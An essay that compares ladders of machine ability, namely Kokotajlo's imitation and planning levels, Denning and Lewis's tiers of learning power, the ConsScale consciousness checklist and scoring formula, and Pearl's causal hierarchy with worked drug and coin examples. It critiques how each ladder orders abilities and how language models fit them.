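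He explicitly describes one step as inclusion, saying that level 4 contains level 3 as a special case. If the forager can imagine the results of any plan, she can also imagine doing what her neighbour did. Level 6 also uses imitation and planning, but applies them to ways of thinking instead of routes through the wood.

The claim about computation is plausible, but risk matters too. Although copying a neighbour may take a more complicated brain than trying patches at random, it exposes the forager to the bear less often.

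The claim about power is harder to test, because the condition "if done right" can be used to excuse any failure. Godfrey-Smith describes a model by Alan Rogers in which a population learns by trial and error until a mutant appears that copies others. The mutant avoids the loss of fitness that comes with learning, so its descendants spread. As copiers become common, they increasingly copy one another, and when the environment changes many of them are left with outdated behaviour. Individuals who learn for themselves then recover, until the two types balance. At that point the average fitness is the same as before copying appeared.

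Blind copying therefore benefits the first copiers but leaves the population no better off. A level 3 forager does more than copy blindly, because she picks out successful individuals who resemble her. Kokotajlo could fairly say that the model shows imitation done badly. He also grants that a level 3 system can behave much like a planner in many settings, but expects it to fall behind where there is nobody good to copy.

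### Where people, AlphaZero and GPT-3 belong

Kokotajlo had thought that people were at level 6 of this ladder, although most of their thinking happens at lower levels. Readers who tried to place real systems on it soon disagreed with him. One put most people at levels 4 to 5. The same reader put AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that taught itself board games, at level 5, and GPT-3, an early large language model, at level 4 with the right prompting.

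He gave himself as an example. After reading about expected utility, which weighs how good each outcome would be by how likely it is, he began using it for some of his own decisions, which was imitation. Later he read about cases in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dominates the calculation. He imagined how his method would handle them and decided to keep it with some changes.

The disagreement was over the word "and" in level 6. The reader thought the level required learning ways of thinking from both imitation and imagined experience, while Kokotajlo meant either one. People often copy ways of thinking, for instance at school, but the reader thought far fewer could improve a method by imagining how it would perform. Kokotajlo agreed to split the level in two. The reader placed imagined experience higher because they considered it harder, whereas levels 3 and 4 are ordered by inclusion.

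Nobody in the exchange questioned AlphaZero's place, although it is the stranger case. It started with the rules of each game and no examples of how anyone else had played. If it belongs at level 5, it got there without level 3, which a strict ladder does not allow.

AlphaZero also shows that planning includes the ability to imitate only when the planner has others to observe. Kokotajlo's planner builds its model of the world from memories, including memories of how others fared, so it can always consider doing what they did. Programmers gave AlphaZero its model, the rules of the game, and it learned only from games against itself.

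### Ranking machines by learning power

Peter Denning and Ted Lewis wanted a ranking that didn't depend on any definition of intelligence, partly because people tend to project human qualities onto machines. They published the first version in *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (American Scientist, 2019). The revised version, in Communications of the ACM (Denning and Lewis, 2024), has the eight tiers mentioned earlier.

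| Level | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automation | Basic automation |
| 1 | Rule-based systems | Rule-based systems |
| 2 | Supervised learning | Supervised learning |
| 3 | Unsupervised learning | Unsupervised learning |
| 4 | Multiagent interactions | Generative AI |
| 5 | Creative AI | Reinforcement learning |
| 6 | Aspirational AI | Human-machine interaction |
| 7 | (none) | Aspirational AI |

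In supervised learning, a trainer shows the machine examples with the right answers, such as photographs labelled with people's names. In unsupervised learning, the machine improves without a trainer, for instance by sorting data into groups. Nobody has built "aspirational AI", which would understand, be conscious or feel compassion.

Under the later version's rule, one machine is more powerful than another if it can learn, in a reasonable time, some tasks that the other can't. Two machines can therefore each be more powerful than the other, and the levels in the table provide examples.

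Under the rule, levels 2 and 3 are each above the other. In 1988, researchers at NASA built AutoClass, an unsupervised program that sorted 5,425 infrared observations into classes without the labelled examples that supervised learning needs. Its classes matched the astronomers' except in one case, which the astronomers regarded as a new discovery. But a program cannot learn the names of people in photographs by sorting the photographs by similarity, while a supervised network can learn them from labels.

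The same happens at levels 4 and 5 of the later version. AlphaZero learned Go in 13 days by playing itself. A program that learns only by predicting text couldn't do that for a new game nobody had written about. A language model can, however, learn to write a letter of condolence, which AlphaZero's method can't easily teach because no rule defines a win. American Scientist concedes that the method may not work in social systems, where a machine has to infer the game by watching people play.

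The 2019 version says that machines at a lower level can't learn functions that higher ones can, which leaves the same gap.

The later rule depends heavily on the phrase "in a reasonable time". According to Communications of the ACM, a large enough neural network, given enough examples, can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. This is already true at level 2, so for tasks of this kind the higher levels can add only speed or a way to do without the examples. How much that helps depends on the task and on what data people already have, so the order can change from one task to the next.

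Human-machine interaction isn't a way of learning. The authors say that people and machines can often work well together through simple interfaces that use no AI, so this level doesn't need those below it. *Hierarchy of Learning* (2020), a reader's letter in American Scientist, makes a similar complaint about multiagent interactions in the first version, because nothing prevents machines at the lower levels from taking input from several agents.

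The placements are unstable. AlphaZero moved up two levels between 2019 and 2024 because the categories changed, although the program stayed the same. In 2019 it was an example of unsupervised learning, at level 3. In 2024 it was an example of reinforcement learning, at level 5, with generative AI between the two levels.

They also conclude from their hierarchy that no machine built so far has any intelligence, and suggest that human intelligence might not be computable. Neither claim follows from the ranking. Because the hierarchy deliberately avoids defining intelligence, it can't show that a machine lacks it. It also lists only existing machines, so it can't establish what future ones will be unable to do.

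### Imitation before reward

Language models reach two levels of Kokotajlo's ladder in reverse order, learning by imitation (level 3) before they learn from their own rewards (level 2). In pretraining, a model learns to continue human text. It receives rewards for its own attempts only later, in a stage that Communications of the ACM describes, in the case of ChatGPT, as "final adjustments".

Pretraining fits level 3 because the model learns from others before anyone rewards it for anything. Someone could object that it is less selective than the forager, who copies people who succeed. A model in pretraining learns to predict bad advice as well as good, which makes it more like the blind copiers in Rogers's model, but blind copying is also a way of learning from others.

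Pretraining supplies the right answer, the token that the writer used, whereas a reward measures how good a system's own action was and leaves the system to find a better one. This difference answers another objection, that pretraining already contains a reward because the training procedure measures how well the model predicted each token. Pretraining is closer to how Pavlov's dogs learned what follows a bell, without having to do anything first.

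On this comparison, language models and animals start in a similar way. Godfrey-Smith thinks that creatures that learn what predicts what probably evolved before creatures that learn from reward. Models and animals differ in what they predict. A dog that predicts food still has to go and eat it, but a model that predicts the next move a chess player will write makes that move by outputting its prediction. Because the model predicts things people did, predicting them well amounts to imitating people.

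A third objection concerns what counts as a model's life. Kokotajlo separates what worked for an agent's ancestors from what the agent learns during its own life. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so one could treat all its training as ancestry. Pretraining and reinforcement learning would then both belong to level 1, and the model's level would depend on what it can do within a conversation. On this view there is no reversal, but the ladder no longer distinguishes between the two main stages of training.

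One practical reason to pretrain language models before using reinforcement learning is that a system can learn from reward only if some of its early attempts succeed. Suppose a model chooses at random from 50,000 tokens and the correct answer is ten tokens long. There are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible answers, so the model would practically never find the right one and receive a reward. A pretrained model makes sensible attempts from the start, which gives reinforcement learning something to improve.

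Go is different because one player wins even when both play at random. AlphaZero could therefore learn from reward from the start, without imitation. How often a beginner succeeds by luck determines which kind of learning has to come first.

The reversal shows that systems do not always acquire abilities in the ladder's order, and that imitation does not always depend on first learning from reward. Kokotajlo comes close to claiming an order of acquisition when he writes that selecting algorithms for faster and more general learning takes them up the hierarchy until they become agents. That could still be true as a general trend, but the ladder is not a reliable way to predict which ability a new system will gain next.

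The inclusion between planning and imitation is unaffected, because it concerns what each method can do, regardless of which is learned first. AlphaZero is a problem for that claim because it had nobody to copy, and changing the order of its training wouldn't help.

A larger reversal is that language models start with words, which enter Dennett's tower only on the Gregorian floor, above reflexes, habits and planning. Dennett argued that people, too, use words before they understand them, and that understanding grows out of the practice. But a child has already spent months learning from reward before beginning to talk, unlike a language model.

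## ConsScale, a ladder with a scoring formula

Raúl Arrabales, Agapito Ledezma and Araceli Sanchis, computer scientists at Carlos III University of Madrid, developed ConsScale between 2008 and 2010 to measure progress towards conscious machines. It has a checklist of 44 skills and a formula that turns the results into a score from 0 to 1,000. Readers who tried to place AlphaZero and GPT-3 on Kokotajlo's ladder, by contrast, had to rely on their own judgement.

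The scale covers only what consciousness does. Philosophers often separate the "easy problems" of consciousness, such as how a mind directs its attention or reports its own state, from the "hard problem" of why any of this feels like something. Arrabales writes in the *ConsScale Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* on his website, Conscious Robots, that ConsScale deals with the easy problems and makes no claim about feeling. Someone who thinks no machine can feel anything could therefore still use the scale as a ladder of cognitive abilities.

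### Thirteen levels, from an amino acid to an adult

| Level | Name | Sample skills | Biological analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Disembodied | None (no clear boundary with the surroundings) | Amino acid in a protein |
| 0 | Isolated | None (a body that does nothing) | Isolated chromosome |
| 1 | Decontrolled | None (sensors and actuators that don't work together) | Dead bacterium |
| 2 | Reactive | Fixed reflexes | Virus |
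| 3 | Adaptive | Learning new reflexes, sensing its own body | Earthworm |
| 4 | Attentional | Choosing what to attend to, trial and error, basic planning | Fish |
| 5 | Executive | Switching between tasks, pursuing several goals | Four-legged mammal |
| 6 | Emotional | Assessing its own state, generalising lessons | Monkey |
| 7 | Self-conscious | Recognising itself, learning to use tools | Child of 18 months |
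| 8 | Empathic | Modelling others, imitating them, making tools | Chimpanzee |
| 9 | Social | Lying, reporting mental content, developing a culture | Child of four |
| 10 | Human-like | Advanced language, passing the Turing test | Adult human |
| 11 | Super-conscious | Managing several streams of consciousness in one body | None |

Levels 6 to 9 follow four stages of child development proposed by the psychologist Michael Lewis: "I know", "I know I know", "I know you know" and "I know you know I know". For example, at level 6, a girl knows where the biscuits are. At level 7, she also knows that she knows. At level 8, she knows that her brother knows too. At level 9, she knows that he knows that she knows, so she can't expect him to believe her if she says she doesn't. This sequence places a model of oneself one level below models of other people.

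An agent reaches a level only if it has every skill on that level and all the levels below. An agent that has all the skills of levels 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 but lacks some from level 4 is at level 3, below a simpler agent that has only the skills of levels 2, 3 and 4.

The agent also needs certain components. Level 3 requires a memory, level 4 a mechanism for directing attention, and level 7 some representation of the self. *Strategies for Measuring Machine Consciousness* (Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis, 2009) gives a good reason for looking inside the agent. A programmer could write a fixed script that imitates conscious behaviour and fools anyone who only watches from outside.

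The rule makes each level include the ones below by definition, but the skills themselves don't contain one another. Lying, for example, doesn't involve backing away from a wall, and someone could write a program that bluffs at poker but has no body. Showing that lying depends on reflexes would require evidence about how agents work, which the rule doesn't provide.

### From a checklist to a score

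Someone who rates an agent first records which skills it has, and then calculates the ConsScale Quantitative Score (CQS) in three steps.

The first step gives each level a score between 0 and 1:

Lᵢ = (n + 10 − Jᵢ)³ / 1,000, or 0 if n = 0

Here *n* is the number of skills the agent has on level *i*, and Jᵢ is the total number of skills on that level. The 10 is the number of skills on level 4, the largest level. An agent with six of the ten skills on level 4 scores 6³/1,000 = 0.216 there, while one with nine scores 0.729. ConsScale's designers chose a steep curve because they expect skills on the same level to reinforce one another, so that each new skill adds more than the last.

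ConsScale's formula includes the term 10 − Jᵢ, where Jᵢ is the number of skills on level i, so that levels with few skills would count as much as levels with many. This works for complete levels, which all score 1, but not for incomplete ones. Level 5 has five skills, so an agent with one of them scores (1 + 5)³/1,000 = 0.216 on that level. An agent needs six of the ten skills on level 4 to get the same score there.

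The second step adds up the levels. Each level counts for less than the one below it:

CLS = (L₂/1)² + (L₃/2)² + (L₄/3)² + … + (L₁₁/10)²

The result is the Cumulative Level Score. A complete level 2 contributes 1, a complete level 3 contributes 1/4, and a complete level 10 contributes 1/81. The highest possible total is about 1.55.

The third step stretches this total onto a scale from 0 to 1,000:

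CQS = (exp(CLS⁵ / K) − 1) / 10, with K = 0.97062765

The function exp(x) is 2.718… raised to the power x. The constant K was chosen so that an agent with every skill would score exactly 1,000, according to Conscious Robots. An agent with all of level 2 and nothing else scores 0.18. The score rises to 2.22 with level 3 added, 12.21 with level 4 added, 200.03 with everything up to level 7, and 745.74 with everything up to level 10.

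### Three game bots and a chatbot

ConsScale's creators tested the scale on bots they had written for Unreal Tournament 3, a video game in which players shoot one another. The bots could run, turn and fire. They could also see other players, detect collisions and damage to their bodies, and count their ammunition.

- Reactive-Bot had fixed reflexes, such as backing away whenever it bumped into another bot. It has all of level 2 and scores 0.18.
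- Adaptive-Bot could also learn new responses, such as running somewhere safer when it was taking damage. It has all of levels 2 and 3 and scores 2.22.
- Attentional-Bot could also pay attention to other players, judge whether they were friends or enemies, and escape when attacked. It has six of the ten skills on level 4, so its CLS is 1 + 0.25 + (0.216/3)² = 1.255, and it scores 2.38.

Attentional-Bot is still at level 3, and its six extra skills add only 0.16 points to its score. The other four skills, which include learning by trial and error and basic planning, would add almost ten points.

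To rate a bot, raters have to translate each general skill into observable behaviour. In *Assessing and Characterizing the Cognitive Power of Machine Consciousness Implementations*, Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis (2009) do this for an earlier game in the same series. A bot that needs ammunition and goes straight to a pack it saw earlier is selecting relevant information from memory. A bot that uses a barrel as a shield has learned to use a tool, but one that fires a gun hasn't, because guns are built into the game. The authors warn that observers easily see intentions where there are none, since people are used to attributing thoughts to anything that seems to move with purpose.

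Raters also have to decide which skill a behaviour demonstrates. Adaptive-Bot learned to flee through reinforcement learning, a level 5 skill on the checklist, but its developers gave it no credit above level 3. They did credit a later, similarly named bot with that skill.

A quicker method is to read a system's design and assume that it works as described. On Conscious Robots, Arrabales calls the results approximate and "probably too optimistic". His examples include ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966 that picked out keywords in what people typed and replied from a script. He credits ELIZA with five skills, including one from level 9, reporting its mental content accurately. It is still placed at level 2 with a score of 0.18, the same as a bot that backs away from walls.

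Arrabales explains that fluent sentences don't count for much unless lower abilities have produced the thoughts they express, and the formula builds this in. The same level 9 skill adds about 0.003 points to ELIZA's score but almost five points to his rating of a design by the engineer Pentti Haikonen, which has everything up to level 6.

ELIZA's low score seems right, but the formula isn't needed to explain it. ELIZA had no thoughts, so it should have failed the test for reporting them accurately. With a stricter test, it would have had no level 9 skill for the formula to discount.

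### An agent without the lower levels

Now imagine an agent with every skill on levels 5 to 10 and none on levels 2 to 4. It can juggle several goals, recognise itself, work with others, lie to them and pass for a person in conversation, but it has no reflexes and can't learn by trial and error. Its cumulative score is

1/16 + 1/25 + 1/36 + 1/49 + 1/64 + 1/81 ≈ 0.179

and its final score is about 0.00002. Reactive-Bot, which can do little more than back away from things, scores more than 9,000 times as much.

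A single missing skill can lower the score almost as much. Level 2 contains only one skill, the fixed reflex. An agent with all the other 43 skills, including the ability to manage several streams of consciousness, would score 0.005. Adding the reflex would raise its score to 1,000.

These numbers follow from the weights, which Arrabales and colleagues chose because they already believed in the order and wanted to reward agents that developed in it. Someone who believed the reverse could number the levels from the other end, and the same formula would then give a score near zero to an agent without language, however good its reflexes. The scores therefore aren't evidence that higher skills depend on lower ones. Testing that would require a search for real agents that have higher skills without the lower ones. Arrabales and colleagues allow for such agents, which they call "anomalous", and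 the formula can score them.

Conscious Robots recommends that, whenever possible, a test for a higher skill be one that an agent can pass only if it also has all or most of the lower skills. This keeps agents from passing by using tricks, but it also makes exceptions to the ladder's order harder to find. An agent that had a higher skill without the lower ones would fail the test for the higher skill, and the rater would conclude that the order had held.

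The authors' argument for their weights doesn't depend on the order being universal. They think an agent that acts in the world is better off with sensing, adaptation and attention than with only planning and task-switching, if the second combination is even possible. This is clearly true in a shoot-out, where a bot that plans an ambush but doesn't notice bullets will be killed before it can carry out the plan. It is much less clear for an agent that only answers letters.

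### Rating a language-model agent

The nearest thing to this anomalous agent is a language model. ConsScale applies to software agents as well as robots, and the FAQ on Conscious Robots treats sending a message as equivalent to a physical action. A rough rating by the quick method, for a current language model with tools and a file for notes, might look like this:

| Level | Plausibly present | Doubtful or missing | Skills |
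|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fixed responses | | 1 of 1 |
| 3 | Learning new responses, using its notes | Sensing its own body | 1 of 2 |
| 4 | Selecting information, trial and error, basic planning and six others | Representing where objects are in relation to its own body | 9 of 10 |
| 5 | Switching tasks, pursuing several goals, judging progress, planning for all of them | Reinforcement learning on its own | 4 of 5 |
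| 6 | Generalising lessons | Emotions, feelings, a map of its body | 1 of 5 |
| 7 | Planning with itself as an actor, imagining outcomes, learning to use tools | Recognising itself, relating itself to what it perceives, does and feels | 3 of 7 |
| 8 | Modelling others, imitation, collaboration, social planning, making tools | | 5 of 5 |
| 9 | Lying, reporting its thoughts | Learning new kinds of deception, developing a culture | 2 of 4 |
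| 10 | Advanced language, passing the Turing test | Adapting its environment to its needs, building a civilisation | 2 of 4 |

Many of these entries are debatable. An agent that writes a program, reads the error message and fixes the mistake is learning by trial and error in the ordinary sense. Writing a small program for its own later use is a reasonable equivalent of making a tool. Reinforcement learning is doubtful because developers carry it out during training, not the agent itself. The credit for reporting its thoughts is generous, but Arrabales gave ELIZA the same credit for doing much less.

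The formula gives the language-model agent a score of 2.40, slightly above the 2.38 for Attentional-Bot, which could tell friends from enemies in a video game. But the agent ranks below the bot under the rule about complete levels. It lacks one of the two skills on level 3, so it is at level 2, with ELIZA and the virus.

The agent's missing skill is sensing its own body, though whether it lacks this skill is partly a matter of interpretation. In the video game, a bot can show the skill by looking for a health pack when its health is low. A language-model agent arguably does the same if its software tells it how much of its computing budget is left and it learns to take shorter routes when the budget runs low. If the rater accepts this, the score rises from 2.40 to about 15, more than an agent gets for completing level 4. If the agent loses its notes file and the rater counts only learning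 that outlasts a conversation, the score falls to about 0.4, although all three scores are for the same model.

Its conversational abilities make much less difference. ConsScale lists the Turing test as a level 10 skill, and Conscious Robots' *ConsScale Levels of Consciousness* calls it the "obvious test" for that level. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Strategies for Measuring Machine Consciousness*, Arrabales and colleagues considered the test too demanding to be useful for most machines, because it could detect only human-level consciousness.

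Language models have since passed the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, judges picked it as the human over the real person 73% of the time. They picked ELIZA, included for comparison, 23% of the time.

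Without the instructions, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human only about a third of the time, and a longer test with expert judges might also turn out differently. Still, GPT-4.5 passed a recognisable version of the test without a body, let alone the precise, updated map of its body that ConsScale requires at level 6. The test is supposed to mark human-like consciousness, near the top of the scale, but passing it doesn't seem to require several of the skills at lower levels.

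Passing the Turing test adds about 0.06 points to the score of the agent in the table, while the ability to sense its own body would add more than 200 times as much.

### What the authors claim for the order

Arrabales and his colleagues intended the scale as a plan for building conscious machines as well as a way of rating them. Researchers at the time were working separately on attention, emotion, imagination and other parts of the mind, and it wasn't clear how the work would fit together. The scale suggests which abilities to build first. For example, the FAQ on Conscious Robots recommends building empathic agents (level 8) before social ones (level 9), which makes sense, since an agent that can't tell what others know will have trouble deceiving them. Arrabales adds that other plans are possible and that it is an open question whether this one is best.

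ConsScale's order follows the sequence in which its authors think abilities appeared in evolution and appear in childhood. In his doctoral thesis, *Evaluation and Development of Consciousness in Artificial Cognitive Systems* (2011), Arrabales Moreno admits that nobody has rigorously demonstrated this approach for consciousness, although he considers it undeniable that cognitive abilities form a hierarchy associated with evolution.

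The animal evidence that Godfrey-Smith collected fits ConsScale's lower levels better than its higher ones. Animals do seem to have reflexes before anything else. But ConsScale puts imitation at level 8, the chimpanzee level, above self-recognition and tool use, even though some tortoises can imitate.

Evolution and childhood also show only the order in which living things acquire abilities, which machines needn't follow. Arrabales Moreno partly concedes this in his thesis, where he writes that the scale would misjudge any form of consciousness radically different from ours. He thinks it is valid at least for systems that imitate the mechanisms of the human brain, as most machine-consciousness projects of the time tried to do. Developers don't design language models to copy how a brain develops from reflexes upwards. If the scale is valid only for brain-like designs, we learn little about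 a language-model agent's abilities from its score of 2.40.

*Strategies for Measuring Machine Consciousness*, by Arrabales and colleagues, also says that if a measure like ConsScale gives high scores to machines that don't behave as expected, researchers should revise the assumptions behind it. The paper doesn't discuss the opposite failure, in which a machine behaves in many of the expected ways but scores very low. Language models are an example of this failure, which seems an equally good reason for revision.

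In the same paper, Arrabales and colleagues argue against relying on the score alone. They call a single number "too reductionist", because two machines may be strong in different ways, and they want any good measure to give a profile as well. ConsScale's profile is a radar chart, with one spoke for each level from 2 to 10 and the level's score marked along it. They compare the chart to a clock face, on which the machines of 2009 had mostly filled only the first three hours. The language-model agent's score of 2.40 doesn't show what it can and can't do, but its chart would, with a full spoke at level 8, fairly long ones at levels 3, 4 and 5, and short ones at levels 6 and 7.

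### From a line to a network

Arrabales, Ledezma Espino and Sanchis de Miguel (2008) called ConsScale a "linear incremental scale". Their paper *The Cognitive Development of Machine Consciousness Implementations* (2010) instead treated it as a partially ordered set and proposed a network of dependencies between individual skills.

The thesis derives the network from four sequences:

- **Emotion:** emotions, feelings, conscious feelings, faked emotions
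- **Perception and action:** perception, adaptation, attention, switching between tasks, planning, imagination
- **Theory of mind:** the four stages from "I know" to "I know you know I know"
- **Learning:** trial and error, reinforcement, abstract learning, tool use, social learning

An agent can be far along one sequence and near the start of another. The theory-of-mind sequence, for example, includes most of the skills on levels 6, 7 and 8 and ends with two on level 9, lying and learning new ways to deceive. In his slides, Arrabales Moreno omits tool-making from this sequence, although it is also a level 8 skill. The sequence therefore gives no reason to think that an agent must recognise itself before it can make a tool.

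This fixes the least plausible part of the original scale, the implication that every skill depends on all the skills on every lower level. If that were true, only 1,279 of the roughly 17.6 trillion profiles of the 44 skills could occur, and a single exception would refute the whole order. In a network, an exception refutes one link, and the others can still hold. Researchers can also test each link separately, for example by disabling an agent's memory and checking whether it can still plan.

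The revision also moved some skills to different levels. Five of them, including choosing which sensory information is relevant and deciding what to store in memory, went from level 4 to level 3. Attentional-Bot has all five, so it still has a complete level 3. Adaptive-Bot has none of them, so under the new list it would drop to level 2, the reactive level, although it learns the same way as before.

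The revised scale kept the reference scores, from 0.18 for level 2 to 1,000 for level 11. It also kept the rule about complete levels, so a missing skill near the bottom can still leave an agent at a low level, even if no higher-level skill depends on it.

Some of the links are doubtful too. The learning sequence starts with trial and error and ends with learning from others, but language models begin by learning from others. The theory-of-mind sequence starts with emotions, feelings and a map of one's own body, so it makes the ability to model others depend on them. A language model has no body to map, so if it can predict what a character in a story falsely believes, that is evidence against this link.

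## Pearl's ladder of causation and the proof behind it

ConsScale's designers based the order of its levels on evolution and child development, and nobody has proved that order. The "ladder of causation" of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, ranks questions about cause and effect by the information needed to answer them. It has only three rungs, but there is a mathematical proof that they are distinct. The proof doesn't establish which rung a machine is on.

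### Seeing, doing and imagining

Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, had already described three levels of causal question, each needing more detailed information than the one below. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sets them out like this:

| Rung | Activity | Notation | Sample question |
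|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Seeing | P(y \| x) | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? |
| 2. Intervention | Doing | P(y \| do(x)) | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? |
| 3. Counterfactuals | Imagining | P(yₓ \| x′, y′) | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

P(y | x) is the probability of y among the cases where x happens to be true. For example, a shop can estimate from its receipts the probability that a customer who buys toothpaste also buys floss.

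P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone intervenes to make x true. Suppose the shop wants to know what will happen if it doubles the price of toothpaste. Old receipts may mislead it, because the shop may have raised prices only when demand was high.

P(yₓ | x′, y′) is the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ happened instead. In Pearl's example, the question is what Joe, who had two years of college, would earn now if he had finished.

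Pearl puts counterfactuals at the top because they include the other two levels, interventions and associations. Someone who knows what sales would have been at any price also knows what doubling the price does. Someone who knows the effect of every action, including no action, also knows what happens when nobody interferes. The inclusion is between kinds of information, not between abilities.

Pearl's rule is that answering a question on one rung requires information from that rung or a higher one. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (2023) reverses this, requiring information from the previous levels. Under Pearl's rule, lower-rung information isn't enough, but researchers don't have to collect it first. For example, a researcher who assigns a drug by tossing a coin learns what the drug does without recording who would have chosen to take it.

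In 2018 Pearl placed almost all the learning machines of the time, including deep learning systems, on the first rung. He argued that a program belonged there if it only fitted a property of the data it had observed, no matter what it optimised.

He also wrote that children learn the effects of interventions by playing with things, and that AI planners learn them by acting. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) lists reinforcement learning on rung 2. The 2023 review puts most animals on rung 1, but crabs and bees learn from the results of their own actions, so they should be on rung 2 too, at least for actions they have tried. Kokotajlo's forager, who imagines how a plan will turn out, also asks a rung 2 question, although "imagining" is Pearl's word for rung 3.

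### One drug, three answers

Pearl and his colleagues define the rungs with a structural causal model, which is a set of rules, one for each observed variable. Each rule sets its variable's value from other variables and from hidden background factors that vary at random. We observe by running the model unchanged. We intervene by replacing one variable's rule with a fixed value and leaving the other rules alone. We answer a counterfactual question by keeping the hidden factors that produced what really happened, changing one rule and running the model again.

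Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which the three rungs seem to give conflicting results for a drug. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. The drug saves resistant patients and kills the others. Nearly all resistant patients have high blood pressure, nobody else does, and doctors give the drug mainly to people with high blood pressure.

- **Seeing:** 74% of patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't.
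- **Doing:** if everyone had to take the drug, 25% would survive. If nobody took it, 40% would.
- **Imagining:** among untreated patients who died, the drug would have saved about 2%. Among untreated patients who survived, it would have killed about 89%.

The drug looks good on rung 1 because doctors were giving it to the right people. A health minister who read only the survival rates might make it compulsory, and more patients would die.

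### Two coins that look the same

In the drug example we know the rules. A scientist usually has only data, and different rules can produce the same data.

Let X and Y each be 0 or 1. In model A, X is a fair coin and Y copies X, as a lamp follows its switch. In model B, a hidden fair coin U sets both X and Y, like two lamps on one switch in another room. Anyone who only watches gets the same record from both models:

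| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both X and Y are 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both X and Y are 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| X and Y differ | 0 | 0 |
| Y is 1 after someone sets X to 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

In model A, setting X to 1 always makes Y equal 1. In model B, Y still follows the hidden coin, so it equals 1 only half the time. More observations wouldn't distinguish the models, because both produce the same distribution of observed data.

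### Two drugs that pass the same trial

Experiments have a similar limit. This time X and U are independent fair coins. X is 1 if a patient gets a drug, Y is 1 if the patient recovers, and U is a hidden fact about the patient. In one model, Y = U, so the drug does nothing. In the other, Y = X xor U, which is 1 only when X and U differ. Patients with U = 0 recover only with the drug, and patients with U = 1 recover only without it.

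| U | X | Y if Y = U | Y if Y = X xor U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In a randomised trial, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones recover under either model. The observed data are also the same under both, with each combination of X and Y occurring a quarter of the time. Forcing Y to a value doesn't distinguish the models either, because X still takes each of its two values half the time.

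A patient who didn't get the drug and didn't recover has X = 0 and Y = 0, which means U = 0 in both models. If the patient had taken the drug, Y would still have been 0 in the first model but would have been 1 in the second. A court deciding whether a doctor is to blame for withholding the drug would need to know which model is correct. No clinical trial can settle that, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient.

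Bareinboim and colleagues use a version of this example in which a patient took the treatment and died. They also mention that some researchers doubt whether questions on the upper rungs mean anything, including Dawid, who doubts those on rung 3. Someone who agrees with Dawid would conclude that the two models don't really differ.

### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

The coin examples could be unusual. Bareinboim, Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved that they are typical.

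For a given system, a higher rung "collapses" into a lower one if knowing every fact on the lower rung, as if from unlimited data, is enough to answer every question on the higher rung. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem states that this almost never happens. For almost every causal model, another model matches it on everything on the lower rung but differs on the higher one.

"Almost every" refers to structural causal models with a given finite set of observed variables and no causal loops. The proof treats models that agree on all rung 3 facts as one point in a space, and shows that the set of points where any collapse occurs has zero volume, just as a line has zero area. A model picked at random from any smooth distribution therefore has zero chance of being an exception.

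Rung 1 data never fully determine the answers on rung 2, but rung 2 data sometimes do determine the answers on rung 3. In model A, for example, experiments show that Y always equals X, so we also know what Y would have been in any particular case if X had been different.

This certainty is lost if Y matches X in only 999 of every 1,000 trials, whichever value we give X. The experiments then fit two explanations of a trial where X was 1 but Y was 0. The wiring may have been briefly reversed, in which case Y would have been 1 if X had been 0. Or Y may have been stuck at 0, in which case changing X would have made no difference.

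In the other 999 cases, however, the two stories give nearly the same answers. The theorem proves only that lower-rung facts don't determine every higher-rung answer exactly. Those facts can still narrow the possible answers. "Almost every" also doesn't describe the share of real systems, since engineers deliberately build switches, locks and computer circuits that behave very much like model A.

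*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a related result using a different mathematical notion of "negligible". The gap between experiments and counterfactuals remains even if we know the time order of all the variables. The paper also shows that any assumption strong enough to close this gap in general can't be verified statistically, so it has to come from another source, such as knowledge of how a device works.

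### Climbing with an assumption

The theorem doesn't make causal inference impossible, and Bareinboim and colleagues say so. Much of their work is about which assumptions let a scientist climb. One well-known method, back-door adjustment, gets rung 2 answers from rung 1 data:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here z is a variable such as blood pressure. We compare treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure, and then average over the whole population. In the drug example, 23.75% of patients have high blood pressure, and all of those who took the drug survived. Among the remaining 76.25%, only about 1.6% of those who took it survived. The survival rate if everyone took the drug is therefore

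0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016 ≈ 0.25

This is the right answer, and no experiment was needed. But it depends on nothing other than blood pressure influencing both who gets the drug and who survives. If doctors also judged resistance by some sign that nobody recorded, the same calculation would give a wrong answer, and the survival data wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### What the theorem doesn't prove

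The theorem is about complete information on each rung. It implies nothing about the order in which a mind or machine gains abilities. A system could learn from experiments before it learned any statistics. It could also learn a single rung 3 fact in isolation. For example, someone may read in an accident report that the driver would have died without a seat belt, and know nothing about how often drivers wear them.

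Pearl's ladder concerns the information a system has, not how skilfully it reasons. A system may have all the information it needs and still reason badly, but a larger model, a faster computer or more data of the same kind can't make up for missing information.

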